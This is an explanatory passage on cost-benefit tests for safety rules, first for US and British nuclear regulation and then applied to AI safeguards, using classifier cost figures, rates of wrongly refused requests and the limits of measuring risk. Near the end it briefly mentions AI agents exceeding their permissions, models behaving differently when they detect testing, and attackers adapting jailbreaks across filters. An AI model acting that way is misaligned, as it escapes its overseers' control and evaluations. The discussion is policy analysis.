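Whether a safeguard must pass a cost test depends on whether the NRC considers it necessary for adequate protection, which has no numerical definition. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC treated portable pumps and generators as necessary and ordered every plant to have them. This equipment didn't have to pass a cost test, though it might have passed one. The NRC treated filters for the vents of certain older reactors as an optional improvement. Its staff found in 2012 that the benefits they could quantify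 did not exceed the cost, but recommended the filters anyway, partly because they would add a layer of defence. The commissioners ordered stronger vents but never required the filters.

### A price for radiation dose

For the fourth test, the NRC needs to put a money value on safety. It measures the harm from a radiation release in person-rem, which is the average dose in rem multiplied by the number of people exposed. If 1,000 people each receive a thousandth of a rem, the total is one person-rem.

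In 1995 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000. It multiplied a $3m value of a statistical life by a 7.3 in 10,000 chance that one person-rem would cause serious harm such as a fatal cancer, then rounded the result of $2,190. Its revised figure is $5,200 in 2014 dollars, an increase of 160%. The figure rose mainly because the government had raised its value of a statistical life to $9m, which outweighed a lower estimate of the cancer risk per person-rem (Federal Register (2022)).

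An invented example shows what the revision can change. A reactor has a one in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem. A new valve would halve that chance, avoiding an average of 50 person-rem a year, or 1,000 over the plant's remaining 20 years. The valve costs $3m, or $3,000 per person-rem avoided.

At the old price of $2,000, the benefit is $2m, which is less than the valve's cost. At $5,200, the benefit is $5.2m, which is more than the cost. Discounting future benefits at 7% a year reduces this to about $2.8m, which is again less than the cost. A real analysis would also count damage to property, workers' doses and the cost of shutting down the plant for the work. Under a British ratio of ten, the operator would have to fit the valve in all three cases.

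Person-rem calculations are based on the linear no-threshold model, in which the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, however small. If very small doses are harmless, a calculation that adds them up across millions of people will count deaths that never happen.

### How costs grew

President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025, arguing that the agency had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the cost. He directed it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. He also called for strict limits on when the agency may demand design changes after construction has begun, and set a deadline of November 2026 for final rules. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model, saying that the petitioners had not given an adequate basis for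 replacing it.

The British criticism is more detailed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce set up by the prime minister and led by the economist John Fingleton called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The taskforce blamed regulators, government and industry, and one of its main complaints was that standards had kept getting stricter without a matching rise in danger.

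One example is ONR's target for the radiation dose people receive from a nearby nuclear site. ONR treats a one in a million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. Under the linear model, the risk is 5% per sievert, so the target is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and a transatlantic flight gives 0.08. Some dose targets came down in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

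Relevant good practice can also ratchet requirements up. Inspectors settle most cases by comparing a plant with it, and an operator can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it unless an alternative is clearly at least as effective. This saves repeating the same calculation. But if one plant installs an expensive system, the next may have to match it, even though nobody has weighed the cost for the new design. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design in Britain, some inspectors questioned how high it would lift spent fuel, citing the limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative discussed needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable cost and delay.

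Hitachi-GE did add filters to the ventilation of the same design, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton calls the change expensive but gives no price. As a rough estimate, if 100,000 people each avoided that much radiation every year for 60 years (a generous assumption), the linear model implies 0.03 fewer deaths. HSE doubles the value it places on a life for cancer deaths, so the benefit would be about £80,000 at 2003 values. Even if the cost could be ten times the benefit, anything above £800,000 would be grossly disproportionate.

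That result suggests the ratio of ten was not the main problem. According to Fingleton, it applies only at the top of the tolerable band and falls to one at the bottom, where the test becomes an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The larger problem may be that people rarely do the calculation. The taskforce found that operators often estimate how much a safeguard would reduce risk but seldom compare that reduction with the safeguard's cost, and that most of their arguments are qualitative. Many operators expect adding another safeguard to be less trouble than persuading a regulator that it isn't needed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, argued for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94m and nine months.

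Individual cases like these show that the system has produced bad decisions, but we can't tell from them how much safety rules contribute to Britain's high nuclear costs. Fingleton himself says regulation is not the only factor.

In their guidance, the regulators already reject much of what the taskforce criticises. HSE says it is a fallacy that employers must keep raising standards, or that a precaution becomes compulsory once a few companies adopt it. ONR says most of its numerical targets are not mandatory. Fingleton answers that operators and inspectors treat them as requirements anyway. If so, new wording may not change much. In its evidence to the taskforce, ONR (2025) said it supported new nuclear projects but insisted that independent assessment was important.

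### The reforms in 2026

The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Courts have disagreed about the older phrase, and in 2011 a Supreme Court judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Under the proposed test, decision-makers would also consider whether a safeguard might prevent a desirable activity. That would be a large change, because at present operators do not count the benefits society loses when a power station is not built.

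The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle but was more cautious about this one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it undertook to define gross disproportion in law and to maintain the present level of protection. It planned to finish the change by the end of 2026. It also asked an expert panel to clarify which nuclear risks are broadly acceptable, with a report due in June, and expected the regulators to issue revised guidance in December. Unlike the American order, the British plan keeps the linear no-threshold model and the legal dose limits.

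39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* refers to a consultation on new regulatory principles that ONR opened in July. Responsibility for sponsoring ONR was due to pass from the work and pensions department to the energy department on 1 August, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*. The energy department wants more nuclear power stations, and the government plans to give ONR a legal objective to support growth, climate and security goals. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) considers how far such changes could reduce regulatory independence. The concern is reasonable because a regulator has to judge both a safeguard's cost and the risk it removes, and pressure to approve projects could lead it to underestimate the risk.

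### What AI safeguards cost

To apply this method to AI, one could start with the cost, which developers have partly measured. The best figures are for filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers", filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The model also refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version increased computing by about 1% and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

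OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra computing for monitoring covers a different safeguard, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI is less efficient. All these figures come from the developers and leave out engineers' time and any product delays.

To turn such percentages into money, suppose a developer spends $1bn a year on computing to answer 10 billion requests, and loses ten cents of revenue for each harmless request it refuses (invented figures):

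| | First filters | Later filters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $237m | $10m |
| Harmless requests refused | 38 million | 5 million |
| Lost revenue | $3.8m | $0.5m |
| Total yearly cost | about $241m | about $10.5m |

If the filters guard against an accident that would cost $10bn, the first version breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 2.4 percentage points, and the later version when it lowers it by about 0.1 points. With a British ratio of ten, the developer could refuse the later version only if it lowered the chance by less than about 0.01 points, or one in 10,000.

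A safeguard that was too expensive one year may therefore be reasonably practicable the next. HSE allows for this by expecting companies to review their precautions as technology improves. In early 2026, a regulator that relied on the 2025 figures would have greatly overestimated the cost.

Applied to AI, HSE's rules on costs would count the revenue a developer loses when its system wrongly refuses a request, but not the time the user loses, because they exclude costs to other people. The user may lose more than the developer, for instance when a filter blocks a biologist working on a vaccine. An AI regulator would probably want to include users' losses, because leaving them out would make filters too strict.

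Choosing a starting point would be harder for an AI model than for an old power station. A developer can add a filter to a model it runs on its own computers and measure the extra cost against the model as it stands. But a new model resembles a new plant, for which HSE would start from good practice. Good practice in AI is only a few years old and changes quickly. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it can't add a filter to the copies, so the comparison has to come before the release.

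### The missing half of the calculation

Reactor engineers can often calculate how much a safeguard reduces risk. Operators regularly test their cooling pumps and record the failures, so they know how often a pump fails to start. Suppose it fails once in every 100 attempts. If pump failures are independent, two pumps will both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and three will all fail once in a million. Analysts combine thousands of such rates to estimate the chance of a serious accident, then estimate the radiation dose that each kind of accident would cause.

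These estimates can be badly wrong. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators, so their failures were not independent. ONR acknowledges that rare, severe accidents are hard to quantify because there is little experience of them. Even so, engineers can check many of the inputs against operating records.

AI developers have no comparable set of failure rates. They can count how often a filter misses a known attack in a test, but the figure applies only to that model, filter and set of attacks, all of which may change within months. They also can't safely multiply the failure rates of two filters, because attacks are deliberate, unlike pump failures, and an attacker who has beaten the first filter can adapt the same trick to the second. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has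 an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

ONR excludes security from its numerical framework because numerical estimates can't capture the deliberate actions of an intelligent adversary. It instead judges the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and what an attack could do. Much of the danger that AI filters address is also deliberate misuse, the kind of risk for which ONR doesn't use numerical estimates.

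To assess accidents caused by a model's own behaviour, a developer could keep records like those a plant keeps of pump failures. It could record how often its agents exceed their permissions per million tasks, and whether a new monitor reduces the rate. This would be useful, but a more capable model may fail in new ways, and it may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The recorded incidents would also be minor, and nobody knows how many minor incidents correspond to one catastrophe.

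AI also lacks an equivalent of the person-rem. The NRC can convert a dose into expected deaths using a published figure, even if that figure is disputed, but there is no accepted way to do the same for a blocked request about a pathogen. Most people who make such requests could not make a weapon, and a few might find the answer elsewhere. A developer that spent $10.5m on filters and blocked 1,000 dangerous requests would know it had paid $10,500 per request, but not whether that was good value.

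Because the risks are so uncertain, most cases could depend on who bears the burden of proof. A rule like the NRC's would require an AI regulator to show that a safeguard substantially increased safety at a justified cost, while the British duty would require the developer to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Either party would often fail for lack of data. A government could place the burden on developers for cheap safeguards such as the later filters, since wrongly requiring one would waste little money, and demand stronger evidence before imposing a safeguard that would raise the cost of every answer by a quarter.
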